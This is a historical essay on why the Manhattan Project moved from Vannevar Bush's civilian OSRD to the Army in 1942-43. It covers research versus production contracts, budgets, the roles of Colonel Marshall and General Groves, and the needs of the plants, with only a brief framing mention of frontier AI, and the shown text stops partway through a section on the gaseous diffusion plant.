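# Why the atomic bomb project passed from the OSRD to the Army in 1942, and what would move frontier AI the same way

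## What was the OSRD, and how did it come to run uranium research?

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) was the civilian agency that ran most American war research from June 1941 to the end of the Second World War. Its director was Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer who also headed the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research organization. The OSRD contracted the work out to scientists at universities and companies, and it oversaw research on radar, penicillin and the early stages of the atomic bomb. In 1942 and 1943 the bomb project passed to the Army, whose Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan District to build and run it. Private companies now train the most capable artificial intelligence models, and the 1942 transfer is a precedent for a government moving from buying such work to directing it.

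### Bush's committee of June 1940

Before 1940 the federal government paid for very little outside research except in agriculture. The Army and Navy had laboratories, but *Scientists Against Time* (Baxter 1968), the OSRD's official history, describes them as unattractive to leading scientists and always liable to be overwhelmed by routine testing once a war began. The National Academy of Sciences gave advice when a department asked for it, and its research council had no money to start work. The exception was aviation, where the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics had funds from Congress, its own wind tunnels, and the heads of the Army and Navy air forces as members. Bush chaired it, and he wanted something similar for every other kind of weapon.

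The German advance through France in the spring of 1940 made the case urgent. On June 12 Bush showed President Roosevelt a six-point proposal for the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), and Roosevelt approved it in ten minutes, according to Carnegie Science. Bush set up the NDRC without a new law by making it a committee of the Council of National Defense, an inactive body dating from 1916, which gave it contracting powers and presidential money at once (Owens 1994, *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War*). Critics called this an end run by a small group of scientists and engineers, and Bush later agreed.

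The committee had eight members, among them James Conant, the president of Harvard, and one officer each from the Army and the Navy. Bush had promised that it would supplement the services' own research without replacing it. The committee decided early to contract its work out, then a radical step, and wrote to 725 colleges and universities to ask what staff and equipment they had. Bush asked for $10 million for the first year and got $6.5 million.

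A year of work exposed the NDRC's limits. It could show that a device was practical, but the services then had to develop and manufacture it. Its members were unpaid and kept their regular jobs. According to the Department of Energy's *Office of Scientific Research and Development*, it also had the same rank as the military laboratories and the aeronautics committee, which made it hard to coordinate the research of the three. It had no role in military medicine.

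Roosevelt's *Executive Order 8807* (1941), signed on June 28, created the OSRD to deal with this. Bush now answered directly to the President, as he had lobbied to do. He recalled that nothing got done in Washington "unless you organized under the wing of the president." Congress funded him generously, and The Harvard Crimson's *NDRC Led by Conant Formulates Research* reported that it passed his 1944 budget of $135,982,500 without a cut. He could now develop weapons as well as study them. The NDRC continued under Conant as an advisory committee, alongside a new one for medicine.

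The order was narrower on contracts. It let Bush pay outsiders for "studies, experimental investigations, and reports" but didn't mention factories. Roosevelt's *Executive Order 9219* (1942) later gave the OSRD the same war-contract powers that the secretaries of War and the Navy already had. It came in August, after Bush had agreed to let the Army have the large uranium plants, but it suggests that Roosevelt could widen the agency's powers whenever he saw a need.

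### One contract from start to finish

In October 1940 the Navy wanted a portable instrument to measure the oxygen in an aviator's breathing equipment. Linus Pauling, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, built one under an NDRC contract, using the fact that oxygen responds to a magnet much more strongly than other common gases do. The next summer he proposed a new version for a Navy rebreather. The paperwork for this second, very small job shows how the contract system worked.

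A proposal normally began in a section, a small group of specialists in one subject. The idea might come from the section, the Army or Navy, or an Allied government. The section wrote a plan, named possible contractors and estimated the cost and duration. The NDRC then voted at a weekly meeting, Bush made the final decision, and a letter of intent went out so that work could start before anyone had signed a contract (Gross and Sampat, 2022, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*). Urgent requests could go straight to Bush.

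In Pauling's case the discussion began with his letter of June 18, 1941. Bush authorized the work by letter on July 25 and promised a formal contract for $4,250 as soon as possible. Almost seven months later, on February 17, 1942, Pauling (1942) wrote to Irvin Stewart, who ran the OSRD's contract office, that the work was three-quarters done and the contract had still not arrived. He also asked to keep his old project number, because he needed it to use supplies bought under an "A-1-a" preference certificate, a government priority rating that determined which customers suppliers served first.

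The usual contract required the contractor to investigate a stated problem and report by a given date, but left the method to the contractor. Terms were short, often six months, with an informal understanding that the OSRD would extend them if the work went well. The OSRD paid costs and overhead. In a 1945 letter that Owens quotes, Bush explained that such an agreement could have no specifications or competitive bidding because neither side knew what the research would find or how much it would cost. Contractors were paid for working on the problem and reporting, even if they didn't solve it. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *Organizing Crisis Innovation*, conclude that the agency in effect bought research services rather than a particular output. Pauling's job was a partial exception, since he promised to deliver one instrument.

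The OSRD could still tighten its control by changing contract terms. Several companies had refused the first patent clause, which let the government decide who owned any invention, so the NDRC wrote a second that gave the contractor first claim to inventions and the government a free license for defense uses. Uranium contracts began with the second clause, but the OSRD switched them to the first once a bomb looked possible.

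Much of this account of the procedure comes from Stewart and Bush, who designed it. Gross and Sampat warn that such men had policy agendas when they wrote their histories. Pauling's letter at least confirms, from the contractor's side, that work proceeded well before the paperwork was done.

By the time it closed, the OSRD had spent over $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts, roughly 100 of them for uranium. Its own staff peaked at about 1,500, of whom 850 were full-time paid employees. (A Budget Bureau letter that Owens cites lists 1,000 paid and 400 unpaid staff.) It could stay small because other institutions employed the researchers. The radar laboratory at MIT alone had over 4,000 employees at its peak. By October 1941, OSRD research already involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists.

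### Why the bomb material was hard to make

When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and several more neutrons that can split other atoms. If each round of splitting causes a larger one, the reaction grows by itself, and in a bomb it must grow almost instantly. But more than 99 percent of natural uranium is the heavier form uranium-238, which absorbs many of the neutrons and cannot keep such a reaction going. A bomb therefore needed concentrated uranium-235 or another material that splits as readily. In November 1941 a National Academy of Sciences committee estimated that one bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235.

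The two forms of uranium behave alike in chemical reactions, so no ordinary chemical process would separate them. They differ in weight by a little over 1 percent, and every separation method had to rely on that difference.

Plutonium offered a way around the problem. Uranium-238 that absorbs a neutron decays in two steps into plutonium, and experiments at Berkeley had shown that plutonium splits much as uranium-235 does. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, pointed out in July 1941 that chemists could separate plutonium from uranium by ordinary means, since the two are different elements. But making it in quantity required a pile, a large stack of uranium and a material that slows neutrons, in which a chain reaction could keep running. Nobody had built one. Whether the reaction would sustain itself depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in the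 pile led to, which had to be at least 1. In the autumn of 1941 Enrico Fermi, who led the experiments at Columbia University, reported a *k* of about 0.87.

That left five candidate methods, three to separate uranium-235 and two to make plutonium. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account of the project, records how far each had got by the end of 1941:

- Gaseous diffusion pushes a uranium gas through a porous barrier, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. One pass achieves very little. A plant making a kilogram of uranium-235 a day would need about 5,000 stages and many acres of barrier.
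- A centrifuge spins the same gas so that the heavier molecules drift outward. Similar output would take 22,000 machines, each with its own drive. Either plant would cost tens of millions of dollars, by estimates that Smyth calls inaccurate because the engineering was almost entirely unsolved.
- Electromagnetic separation sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more. Smyth, who was a Princeton physicist on the project, had raised this at a committee meeting and heard that it was impossible. By December 6, 1941, Lawrence could collect one microgram an hour. A kilogram at that rate would take over 100,000 years.
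- A pile of uranium and graphite was the Columbia approach. The test structures were cubes about 8 feet on a side or somewhat larger, and the first held 7 tons of uranium oxide. Commercial graphite contained one part of boron in 500,000, and even this trace was a problem.
- A pile of uranium and heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen) might be much smaller, because heavy water absorbs almost no neutrons. It was also very scarce.

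Conant called these five "horses" in a race. In February 1942 he recommended pushing all of them hard until July 1, hoping that one would pull ahead. Meanwhile, the Navy was trying a sixth method, liquid thermal diffusion, in its own laboratory. Gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge had each worked in a single laboratory stage, so for those two methods the engineering was more in doubt than the physics.

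### From the uranium committee to S-1

The government's involvement began with a few physicists, most of them refugees from Europe. In the autumn of 1939 the economist Alexander Sachs brought Roosevelt a letter from Albert Einstein about uranium, and Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium. Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, chaired it, and the other two members were ordnance officers from the Army and the Navy. On November 1 the committee reported that atomic power and an atomic bomb were both possible, and it recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. The first funding was $6,000 from the Army and Navy.

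In June 1940 Roosevelt placed the committee under the NDRC. The reorganized committee had no military members, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The S-1 Committee* (2017) notes, although the Army and Navy kept paying for the work at first. The first uranium contract went to Columbia that November and provided $40,000 for one year to measure how neutrons behave in uranium and carbon. A contract with the University of Chicago shows how renewals worked. It paid $9,500 for seven months of experiments on using beryllium to slow neutrons, and before it ran out the NDRC authorized a second contract for $30,000 with a broader aim.

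By November 1941 the NDRC had approved sixteen uranium projects worth only about $300,000 in total, when the radar laboratory at MIT already had a budget of several million. Bush and Conant had doubted that uranium would produce a weapon in time for this war, but two reports changed their minds over the summer and autumn of 1941. A British review concluded that a uranium-235 bomb was feasible; Bush and Conant saw a draft during the summer and the official report in October. The National Academy committee, under the physicist Arthur Compton, had issued two reports that were vague about weapons, but its third, of November 6, predicted a bomb of "superlatively destructive power" in three or four years if the country made every effort. The committee had not seen the British review, so Bush had two independent judgments that roughly agreed.

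Bush had already won Roosevelt's approval on October 9 for a larger program, with separate funds and a six-member policy group that included the Secretary of War and the Army Chief of Staff. In December he took uranium out of the NDRC and put it under his own supervision. Lawrence, Compton and the chemist Harold Urey became program chiefs, and Eger Murphree, an engineer from Standard Oil, headed a board to plan the plants. By then the uranium section had been renamed "S-1", which didn't reveal its subject. It held its first formal meeting on December 18, eleven days after Pearl Harbor. The NDRC had spent about half a million dollars on uranium, and appropriations under the OSRD came to $14.6 million.

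### Research, production and who gives the orders

A research contract pays someone to study a problem and report. A production contract pays for a known product in a stated quantity, such as thirty tons of metal. Under military management, an officer decides what to build and in what order, which firm builds it, and who may know about it. This can be combined with either kind of contract, and the Army did take over the OSRD's uranium contracts. The 1942 transfer therefore changed both who directed the contractors and what the contracts bought.

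The second part of that change had started under Bush. His letter to Roosevelt of March 9, 1942, includes an attached list of 26 uranium contracts that add up to about $2.6 million. Most paid for research, and universities held many of them. But at least six, which made up about 44 percent of the money, were for 36 tons of uranium metal in two orders, gas separators, electric power units and a pilot plant building.

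Bush thought one organization should not handle both research and production for long. He later told a House committee that "research and procurement are incompatible", because people whose job is to turn out standard weapons on schedule will resist anything new. He was arguing for keeping research away from production officers, but the same argument gives a research agency a reason not to want factories. In his March letter, he told Roosevelt that the most promising methods should be clear by the summer and that production plants could then start. At that point, "the whole matter should be turned over to the War Department."

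## How did control pass from the OSRD to the Army?

Bush had the handover in mind well before he wrote to Roosevelt in March 1942. Roosevelt had let him discuss construction with the Army in October 1941, and that December Bush told the policy group that the Army should take over once full-scale building began. The handover lasted from June 1942 to May 1943. During that time the OSRD and the Army ran different parts of the project, and the arrangement worked badly in the first summer.

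### How Bush prepared the transfer

On October 9, 1941, Bush told Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace what the British had found, what a bomb might cost and how uncertain it all was. Roosevelt told Bush to find out quickly whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, and to come back to him before moving from research and development to production. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt also gave him permission to explore construction needs with the Army. The Army therefore entered the plan as a builder two months before Pearl Harbor.

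When Bush took uranium out of the NDRC that December, he also separated the science from the engineering. Briggs and Conant recommended the scientific contracts to him, and Murphree's Planning Board recommended the engineering ones. Smyth lists procurement, pilot plants and full-size production plants among the board's duties. The separation mattered the next summer, when the Army took over the board's work and left the laboratories under the OSRD.

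The policy group met on December 16 without Conant and General George Marshall, the Army Chief of Staff. Bush told Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and a guest from the Budget Bureau that the OSRD should press on with the physics, the engineering plans and especially the pilot plants. He wanted the Army to take over when full-scale construction started, which Smyth takes to mean when the pilot plants were ready. In the meantime, he suggested, the Army should assign a technically trained officer to learn about uranium. A section on this group in the Army's official history (Office of the Chief of Military History, 1985) is titled "Preparing for Army Take Over."

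In December Bush had tied the Army's entry to construction, but in his March letter he wanted the War Department to have "the whole matter." Smyth's later summary of the letter mentions only the building of full-scale plants, so it is unclear whether Bush meant to give up the research too. Roosevelt replied within two days. In *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush* (1942), he had no objection, provided Bush himself was certain that the War Department had arranged for "absolute secrecy," and added that time was "very much of the essence." His condition left Bush, a civilian, to judge whether the Army was fit to receive the project. Army representatives began attending S-1 meetings that month, according to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010).

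### The report of June 1942

Bush had expected to pick the most promising methods by the summer and then hand the project over to the Army, but by the middle of May nobody could pick. Conant told him that five methods were about equally likely to succeed, that dropping any one might cause a serious delay, and that the Germans might be some distance ahead. Conant also didn't know whether the bomb would decide the war or only add to other weapons. If it would decide the war, there was virtually no limit to the effort it deserved. On May 23 the S-1 leaders recommended taking all four methods (they now counted the two piles as one) to the pilot-plant stage and to full production planning at once. Gosling says they did so because they couldn't see a front-runner and money was easy to get.

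Bush and Conant put the recommendation into a report dated June 13. Wallace, Stimson and General Marshall approved it, Bush sent it to the President on June 17, and Roosevelt initialed and returned it. As Smyth paraphrases the report, the senior scientists thought it clear that several kilograms of uranium-235 or plutonium would explode with the force of several thousand tons of TNT. They thought all four methods were feasible but couldn't say which was best.

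Bush, Conant and Major General Wilhelm Styer, whom General Marshall had told to follow the project, added their own comments. They argued that if competent scientists believed four separate routes would work, an enemy with enough time could surely succeed too. They admitted that the program would take scientists and materials from other war work, and proposed starting with the parts that interfered least.

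Bush had negotiated a division of labor with the Army, which got process development, engineering design, the purchase of materials and the choice of sites, along with about 60 percent of the next year's budget. The OSRD kept the university research and the pilot-plant studies of the three separation methods. On June 19, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*, Bush gave this work to a new six-member S-1 Executive Committee, chaired by Conant, because the old S-1 section had grown too large to act as a group. The committee decided by majority vote. Only Bush could commit OSRD money, but he ordinarily followed the committee's advice.

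This division was obviously flawed because a pilot plant is a step in developing a process, so each agency was responsible for part of the same job.

### The summer under Colonel Marshall

On June 17 Colonel James Marshall (not the Chief of Staff), who ran military construction for the Corps of Engineers from Syracuse, New York, got a teletype ordering him to Washington. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's 1965 *Colonel James C. Marshall's Interview*, he recalled that Styer handed him five or six sheets of paper, and that he had never heard of atomic fission. He immediately doubted that anyone could build four plants for the estimated price, because he was in charge of a TNT plant that cost more by itself. His first job was to find $15 million so that the OSRD's research contracts would not lapse on June 30. If he remembered correctly, the Army was paying for the OSRD's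 research within days of the President's approval.

Marshall chose New York for his headquarters, which gave the Manhattan District its name. The Army officially established the district on August 13. By then Marshall was working under confusing orders. His written orders told him to report to the Chief of Engineers, General Eugene Reybold. Styer told him to report to Styer's office instead and to tell Reybold only how much money Marshall needed. Colonel Leslie Groves, the deputy chief of Army construction, acted as Marshall's contact in Washington without written orders. When Marshall asked whether Groves was his boss, he was told that Groves was not.

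The best-known dispute that summer was over a site near Knoxville, Tennessee, which the scientists wanted the Army to buy immediately. Marshall held off. Gosling attributes the delay to Marshall's caution, but Marshall said that each scientist had a different idea of how much land the plants needed and how far apart they had to be. The scientists first gave him a distance of four miles, which later became nine.

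Marshall had a point, because by December the project's leaders doubted that the pile plant could safely go in Tennessee, and the Army eventually built it in Washington State. But his waiting had not prevented any mistake, since the Army still put the other two processes in Tennessee. The man who replaced him moved to buy the land there within two days.

The scientists also disagreed among themselves. Lawrence wanted a plant near Berkeley, and Compton wanted plants near Chicago. According to Robert Seidel's *Groves takes command*, Marshall and his deputy, Kenneth Nichols, felt unable to tell technical advice from personal preference. S-1 and the District were parallel organizations, and no one below the policy group had the authority over both to settle their disputes. Gosling blames this arrangement for much of the summer's trouble, including the failure to get a better priority rating for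 materials.

Marshall remembered no conflict, and said nobody had made it very clear that the scientists wanted the land immediately. His account is hard to reconcile with the others, and he was defending his own record 23 years later. Even so, it fits Gosling's diagnosis, because two organizations without an arbiter could disagree for weeks before either had to deal with it.

### Groves and the Military Policy Committee

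By September Bush and the Army agreed that another officer should take over. Bush wanted to set up a policy committee first and let it choose the officer, and he hoped for Styer. The Army moved faster. According to a history from the Y-12 plant, the electromagnetic plant in Tennessee, General Brehon Somervell recommended Groves and Styer went ahead with the appointment while others were still discussing the committee. (Somervell was Styer's superior and ran the Army's supply organization.)

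On September 17 Groves walked into Bush's office and announced that he was in charge. Bush asked Somervell, Styer and the Under Secretary of War about him, and all three vouched for him. Bush still complained that Groves lacked the rank and tact for the work, and wrote, "I fear we are in the soup!" In the museum's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, also from 1965, Groves gave much the same account of that first meeting. He thought Bush was taken by surprise and had been eager to have Styer.

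Groves hadn't wanted the job either. He had just overseen construction of the Pentagon, hoped for a command overseas, and thought the project was unlikely to succeed. The Army promoted him to brigadier general six days after appointing him, which gave him the rank Bush had found missing. Marshall stayed on as District Engineer.

The Military Policy Committee was formed on September 23, at a meeting in Stimson's office. Bush became chairman, with Conant as his alternate, and Rear Admiral William Purnell represented the Navy. Stimson first named Groves as the Army's member, then replaced him with Styer later that day. Groves was to sit with the committee and carry out its decisions.

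Groves gained authority over the OSRD's laboratories through a committee that Bush chaired. Stimson had put Groves in charge of "all Army activities" on the project, in Smyth's words, but the laboratories were not an Army activity. The committee's duties, however, covered research and development as well as materials, production and the use of the bomb, and Groves was its executive officer.

Seidel credits Groves with persuading the meeting to create the committee. Gosling credits Bush, with Stimson's help. Gosling's account is more likely because Bush had been working on the idea before he met Groves.

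The S-1 Executive Committee kept meeting about once a month. Groves and Marshall normally attended, often with people from the companies that would build the plants. The committee's recommendations weren't binding, but Bush and Groves usually followed them.

### What Bush wanted from the transfer

The Army did not seek the project. Marshall was disappointed by his orders because he would never get overseas and would have to work with "long-haired scientists" on something he expected to fail. Groves objected unsuccessfully to his own appointment. Bush raised the transfer in December 1941 and again in March, then worked out the terms in June. Each time he tied it to the start of production, which is consistent with his view that one organization should not handle both research and procurement for long.

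Bush may also have wanted the Army's money. When Marshall heard that the OSRD's contracts were about to run out of money, he asked Styer whether this was why the scientists had come to the Army. Styer told him to figure it out himself. But money can't have been the original motive, because Bush had suggested the handover six months earlier, when he needed only a few million dollars for the next stage.

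Bush does not seem to have wanted to leave the project. In June he kept control of the research, and in September he tried to influence the choice of officer and became chairman of the committee above him. Gosling writes that Bush hoped the committee would give scientists a better hearing than they had had in the summer. Bush also handled the project's dealings with the White House himself until well into 1944. Groves was happy with that, since a visit to the President could take most of a day, although he noticed that at the start Bush didn't always tell him what he was saying there. Bush's conduct from June onward suggests a division in which the Army would do the building while civilians kept some control over policy. That conduct is better evidence than the phrase "the whole matter" in the March letter, which suggests a fuller withdrawal.

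Late in the war, Somervell wanted to put another general in Styer's seat on the committee that supervised Groves. By Groves's account, Bush objected that the newcomer would know nothing, and added that the committee no longer mattered because Groves knew so much more than its members that they had become "completely ineffective in every way." Groves disagreed, and reminded Bush that if the members were ever dissatisfied with him, they could go to Stimson or the President and have him removed. Groves had every reason to remember his supervisors as content, so the story may flatter him. But it is believable that he knew far more than most of them, because he worked sixteen hours a day on one project while Bush and Purnell had other jobs. Conant was the exception, since he gave about half his time to the bomb and formally became Groves's scientific adviser in July 1943.

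### How settled the science was

One explanation for the timing is that the scientists had finished their part and only construction remained. Groves believed this when he took over. In an interview transcribed on Manhattan Project Voices, he said he understood the work to be "very close to the point where we could start making blueprints." He had already followed the Army's side of the project since June and helped choose its main contractor, according to OSTI's *Leslie R. Groves*.

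Groves learned otherwise on his first visit to Compton's laboratory in Chicago. That morning he and the scientists narrowed five competing proposals for cooling a pile to two. They favored helium, but the project later switched to water. In the afternoon the physicists worked out on a blackboard how much material a bomb would need. Groves spotted a mistake in an exponent, which they corrected. When he asked how accurate the answer was, they said it was good to within a factor of ten.

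Groves had expected a margin of error of something like 25 to 50 percent. An engineer can't size a factory on an estimate that could be off by a factor of ten, and Groves compared the task to asking a caterer to prepare food for somewhere between ten and 1,000 guests. A plant designed for three bombs a month might make only three-tenths of a bomb a month.

The methods for producing bomb material were still unproven that autumn. Vibration kept breaking parts of Westinghouse's model centrifuge, and the Military Policy Committee dropped that method in November. The Columbia group working on gaseous diffusion hadn't yet separated any uranium-235 and had no reliable barrier. Plutonium existed only in microscopic samples. Fermi's pile produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction on December 2, 1942, more than five months after Roosevelt initialed the June report. The day before, Groves had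 told the chemical company DuPont to begin designing and building the plutonium plant, which depended on that reaction.

The estimate of how much fissile material a bomb needed rose during 1942. In June it was 5 to 10 kilograms. On December 15, Bush reported to the policy group in the Military Policy Committee's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942, National Security Archive) that it would take about 15 kilograms to get any explosion and 25 to get an efficient one, so a bomb of the June size would probably not have gone off. He also warned that plutonium might not be explosive at all, and that nobody would be sure until the project had made about half a kilogram. The physicists were more confident about uranium-235 and put the odds that it would explode at 95 percent or better.

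The work therefore moved before the science was settled, and also before Bush's own conditions for a handover were met. In December 1941 he had expected to hand over the work when the pilot plants were ready, and in March 1942 when he could select the best methods. Neither had happened by June. In November the Military Policy Committee decided to start on full-scale plants without waiting for pilot plants.

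By June the scientists agreed only that a bomb was possible and that several routes might lead to one. Bush and Conant thought this was enough to go ahead because they believed they were in a race. As late as December Bush guessed that Germany might be six months or a year ahead, though he admitted that he had almost no real information. Waiting to find the best method would have delayed the project, and the Army could start on sites and materials while the research went on.

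### Why historians give different dates

Bush gave up control in pieces, so the date depends on which piece a historian has in mind.

| Date | What the Army gained | What the OSRD kept |
|---|---|---|
| June 17–19, 1942 | Process development, engineering design, materials and sites | University research and pilot-plant studies |
| September 17–23, 1942 | A single officer in charge, who also carried out the decisions of a committee covering research | The research contracts, and the chairmanship of that committee |
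| December 1942 | Roosevelt's approval, on December 28, to build full-scale plants | Research contracts that the District was ready to take over |
| May 1, 1943 | The research contracts | Almost nothing |

Gosling favors June 1942 as the date of the transfer, when scientists began to play a supporting role in a construction job. According to the Department of Energy's account of the uranium committee, the project was ready for complete transfer by December, but the OSRD's role ended for practical purposes on May 1, 1943. Smyth describes joint control from the summer of 1942 through April 1943, with "complete Army control" starting in May.

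Gosling also argues that "no single decision" created the bomb project. In his view, the essentials were in place by January 19, 1942, when Roosevelt returned the National Academy's report to Bush with a handwritten "OK." By then the policy group existed, funds were available, and Roosevelt had agreed in principle to involve the Corps of Engineers.

September 1942 is the best single date for the transfer of control. From then on, one officer could push both research and construction toward the same goal, although the OSRD kept signing the research contracts for seven more months. The District then took over those contracts, but the OSRD, as a civilian agency, later signed several new ones for it on subjects in which the Army wanted to hide its interest.

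## Why could research contracts not build the plants?

The simplest explanation for the transfer is that making bombs required factories, but the OSRD bought research. Norris, writing about Groves's training at West Point, calls the project a "gigantic engineering, construction, and industrial effort," a description its spending supports, and thinks too much attention to a few scientists has hidden this.

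### From $2.6 million to $500 million

In March 1942 the OSRD's 26 uranium contracts averaged about $100,000. The largest paid Metal Hydrides $400,000 for 30 tons of metal. On May 14 Conant told Bush that taking all five methods to the production stage would commit the government to $500 million, about 190 times the combined value of the March contracts. The OSRD's entire budget for the fiscal year then ending was $39.6 million, according to Gross and Sampat. The agency spent $536 million on all its work, from radar to malaria drugs, before it closed, only slightly more than Conant's estimate.

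| Date | What the figure covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | Bush's estimate for physics, engineering plans and pilot plants | $4–5 million | Smyth |
| February 1942 | Conant's estimate for the OSRD's uranium research program | $10–17 million | Department of Energy |
| March 1942 | The OSRD's 26 contracts | $2.6 million | Bush |
| May 1942 | Conant's estimate for taking five methods to production | $500 million | Smyth |
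| June 1942 | The Army's share of the 1943 budget | $54 million | Gosling |
| June 1942 | S-1's share of the 1943 budget | $30 million | Gosling |
| December 1942 | The Military Policy Committee's estimate for the whole program | $400 million | National Security Archive |
| Whole project | Appropriations under the OSRD | $14.6 million | Department of Energy |
| Whole project | Appropriations under the Manhattan District | $2.2 billion | Department of Energy |

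Conant's research estimate held up much better than the production estimates. The OSRD's final total fell inside his range, although this isn't a clean test, because research continued under the District after 1943. The December estimate was supposed to cover the entire program, including the cost of running the plants, but the District's total was more than five times as much. (Gosling says that the December report itemized $500 million, but the report's own total is about $400 million.) Bush and Conant had two years of experience with laboratory costs, but nobody had ever built one of these plants.

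Spending shifted toward the Army soon after the June budget split. By December the Army had put in $85 million from construction funds that the Chief of Engineers controlled, slightly more than the June budget had allotted to the Army and S-1 combined. The OSRD's uranium appropriations for the whole war came to about half of what S-1 was due to get in that one year. One reason may be that the project soon stopped waiting for pilot plants, which were a large part of S-1's job.

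Gross and Sampat put the OSRD's fission contracts at $19 million, more than the Department of Energy's $14.6 million, probably because the two figures count different things. The Department of Energy's figure is the money the OSRD received to spend, while Gross and Sampat's is what the government agreed to pay under the contracts. The OSRD may never have paid the full amount, because the District ended the contracts that were still running and replaced them with its own. Army money could also explain part of the gap, since Marshall had to find $15 million for the OSRD's contracts in his first weeks. Neither explanation accounts for a table in the same paper that lists 100 fission contracts worth $14.4 million. By any of these counts, the OSRD paid for less than 1 percent of the project.

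### Decisive or supplementary

In May, Conant asked whether atomic bombs would be decisive weapons or only supplementary ones. The answer affected the budget because the program would take physicists and materials from other weapons. If a dozen atomic bombs would only add to what ordinary bombers were doing, the project had to compete with those bombers, and above some cost it would not be worth continuing. But if a dozen could settle the war, refusing to pay for them might mean losing it, and there was no obvious limit on what to spend.

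Conant, quoted in Hershberg's *Conant & the Bomb*, thought the Germans might be a year ahead but hardly more, since they had started in 1939 with the same facts as everyone else. He cited Germany's seizure of heavy water and intercepted instructions to its agents in the United States that showed interest in atomic weapons. He imagined a dozen bombs on England opening the way for an invasion. He argued that if the bomb was a "determining factor", "three months' delay might be fatal", but if the military judged it "only supplemental", there was much less need for haste or for "betting heavily".

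The threat of delay made it reasonable to pay for every method at once. Suppose each of the five had a one-in-three chance of working in time, a figure nobody gave in 1942. A program that backed one method would fail two times in three, while one that backed all five would fail only about one time in eight if the methods succeeded or failed independently. They were not fully independent, because both kinds of pile relied on a chain reaction that nobody had yet produced. Still, the extra few hundred million dollars greatly reduced the risk of having no bomb, and how much that reduction was worth depended on the answer to Conant's question.

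Conant also had a less strategic reason for recommending the full program. He admitted to Bush that unless he approved everyone's method, some "disheartened and discontented people" would take their case to the country's leading physicists or the public. Hershberg concludes that Conant made the recommendation out of despair at the lack of consensus.

No one really answered the question. The June report repeated Conant's views almost word for word, and according to Hershberg, Roosevelt asked only, "Do you have the money?" Bush assured him he did. In effect, Roosevelt and his advisers acted as if the bomb would be decisive, because failing to build a weapon that could decide the war would be far worse than wasting money on one that couldn't.

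By December the Military Policy Committee had a more qualified answer. In its report, held by the National Security Archive, the committee said that the project needed one very powerful bomb and the ability to follow it with others, which might end the war if the enemy was already wavering. The committee also gave a reason to continue that did not depend on the war. The pile, one route to a bomb, was also a route to atomic power, and if other nations were going to build atomic power plants, the United States "must be one of those nations." Conant had justified the program as a race, but it now had a peacetime purpose as well, which weakened the link between its budget and the German threat.

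### What the plants needed besides money

The OSRD's contracts relied on existing institutions. Gross and Sampat write that the agency preferred contractors that needed the fewest new staff and the least new equipment and space. A university supplied the laboratory and the payroll, and its scientists already had somewhere to live. No such institution existed in the Tennessee countryside where the Army wanted to put a uranium plant, and a larger grant to Columbia or Berkeley wouldn't have created one.

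A research contract was also wrong for a factory, because the contractor promised only a report. The industrial engineers who reviewed the project in November 1942 started from a required output of about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 or 15 kilograms of plutonium a month. To reach that output, someone had to settle on a design, order parts that would fit together and decide which job came first. If each contractor had chosen its own method, as the OSRD usually allowed, the parts would not have matched.

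The plants first needed land, and the government had to be able to take it from owners who did not want to sell. Roosevelt's order creating the OSRD let Bush hire staff and provide "supplies, facilities, and services," but it didn't mention land or construction. The Corps acquired land routinely because military construction and flood control both require sites. According to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, it received the military construction mission in 1941 and became the main federal agency for flood control.

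The plants also needed electricity. The March list contains one order for electric power units, worth $37,890.75. The official Army history, from the Office of the Chief of Military History, has a whole chapter on where the District would get its power and how it distributed it at the Tennessee and Washington sites. The book's chapters give an idea of what the job involved. Five cover the choice of processes and the four processes the District eventually used, and nine cover land, labor, power, transport, health and the new towns.

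Workers needed those towns because the sites were remote. Department of Energy (2013) photographs show the trailer camp, laundry and shopping center at Oak Ridge, the town the Army built in Tennessee, and their captions compare the wartime town to a frontier boom town. The District had to build and run similar communities in Washington State and New Mexico. At its peak the project employed more than 120,000 people, according to Science News' *Manhattan Project gets into gear*. The OSRD never had more than 850 full-time paid staff, who mostly chose and supervised other people's research.

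The Corps already did much of this work elsewhere. A history of wartime construction on ibiblio reports that three-quarters of the country's construction capacity had shifted to war work by the end of 1941, and that about 5 million people were eventually committed to it. When Marshall got his orders, he was responsible for a TNT plant, and Groves for the Pentagon. Gosling compares the District to a large construction company that bought sites, hired subcontractors, maintained housing and kept accounts. Although the Corps had no expertise in separating uranium, it knew how to find a firm that could design and manage a large job. In June 1942, the month it joined the project, it chose the engineering company Stone and Webster as main contractor, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Manhattan Project*.

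The Corps could also spend more freely. The OSRD's founding order restricted Bush to contracts "within the limits of funds appropriated or allocated". In December 1942 the Military Policy Committee asked Roosevelt to let the Chief of Engineers sign contracts for more money than he had, pay for them from any funds he controlled, and replace the money later. The committee expected to ask Congress for the missing $315 million early in 1943. This was possible only because the Chief of Engineers ran a construction budget large enough to borrow from, whereas Bush had no comparable fund.

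Britain, by comparison, had the science but not the spare industry. Its scientists were still developing their own version of gaseous diffusion. According to the December report, the British planned to test a small model plant in the spring of 1943 but would not build a full-scale one at home even if the model worked. They were short of men and materials and now relied on the Americans for the large effort.

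### The gaseous diffusion plant

The plant later known as K-25, in Tennessee, shows how much the Army had to decide before the research was finished. In the March 1942 list, engineering for gaseous diffusion consisted of a $50,000 contract with the M. W. Kellogg Company for work "leading to design of a pilot plant." Nine months later, the Military Policy Committee proposed a full-scale plant costing about $150 million, 3,000 times as much, excluding the cost of the uranium.

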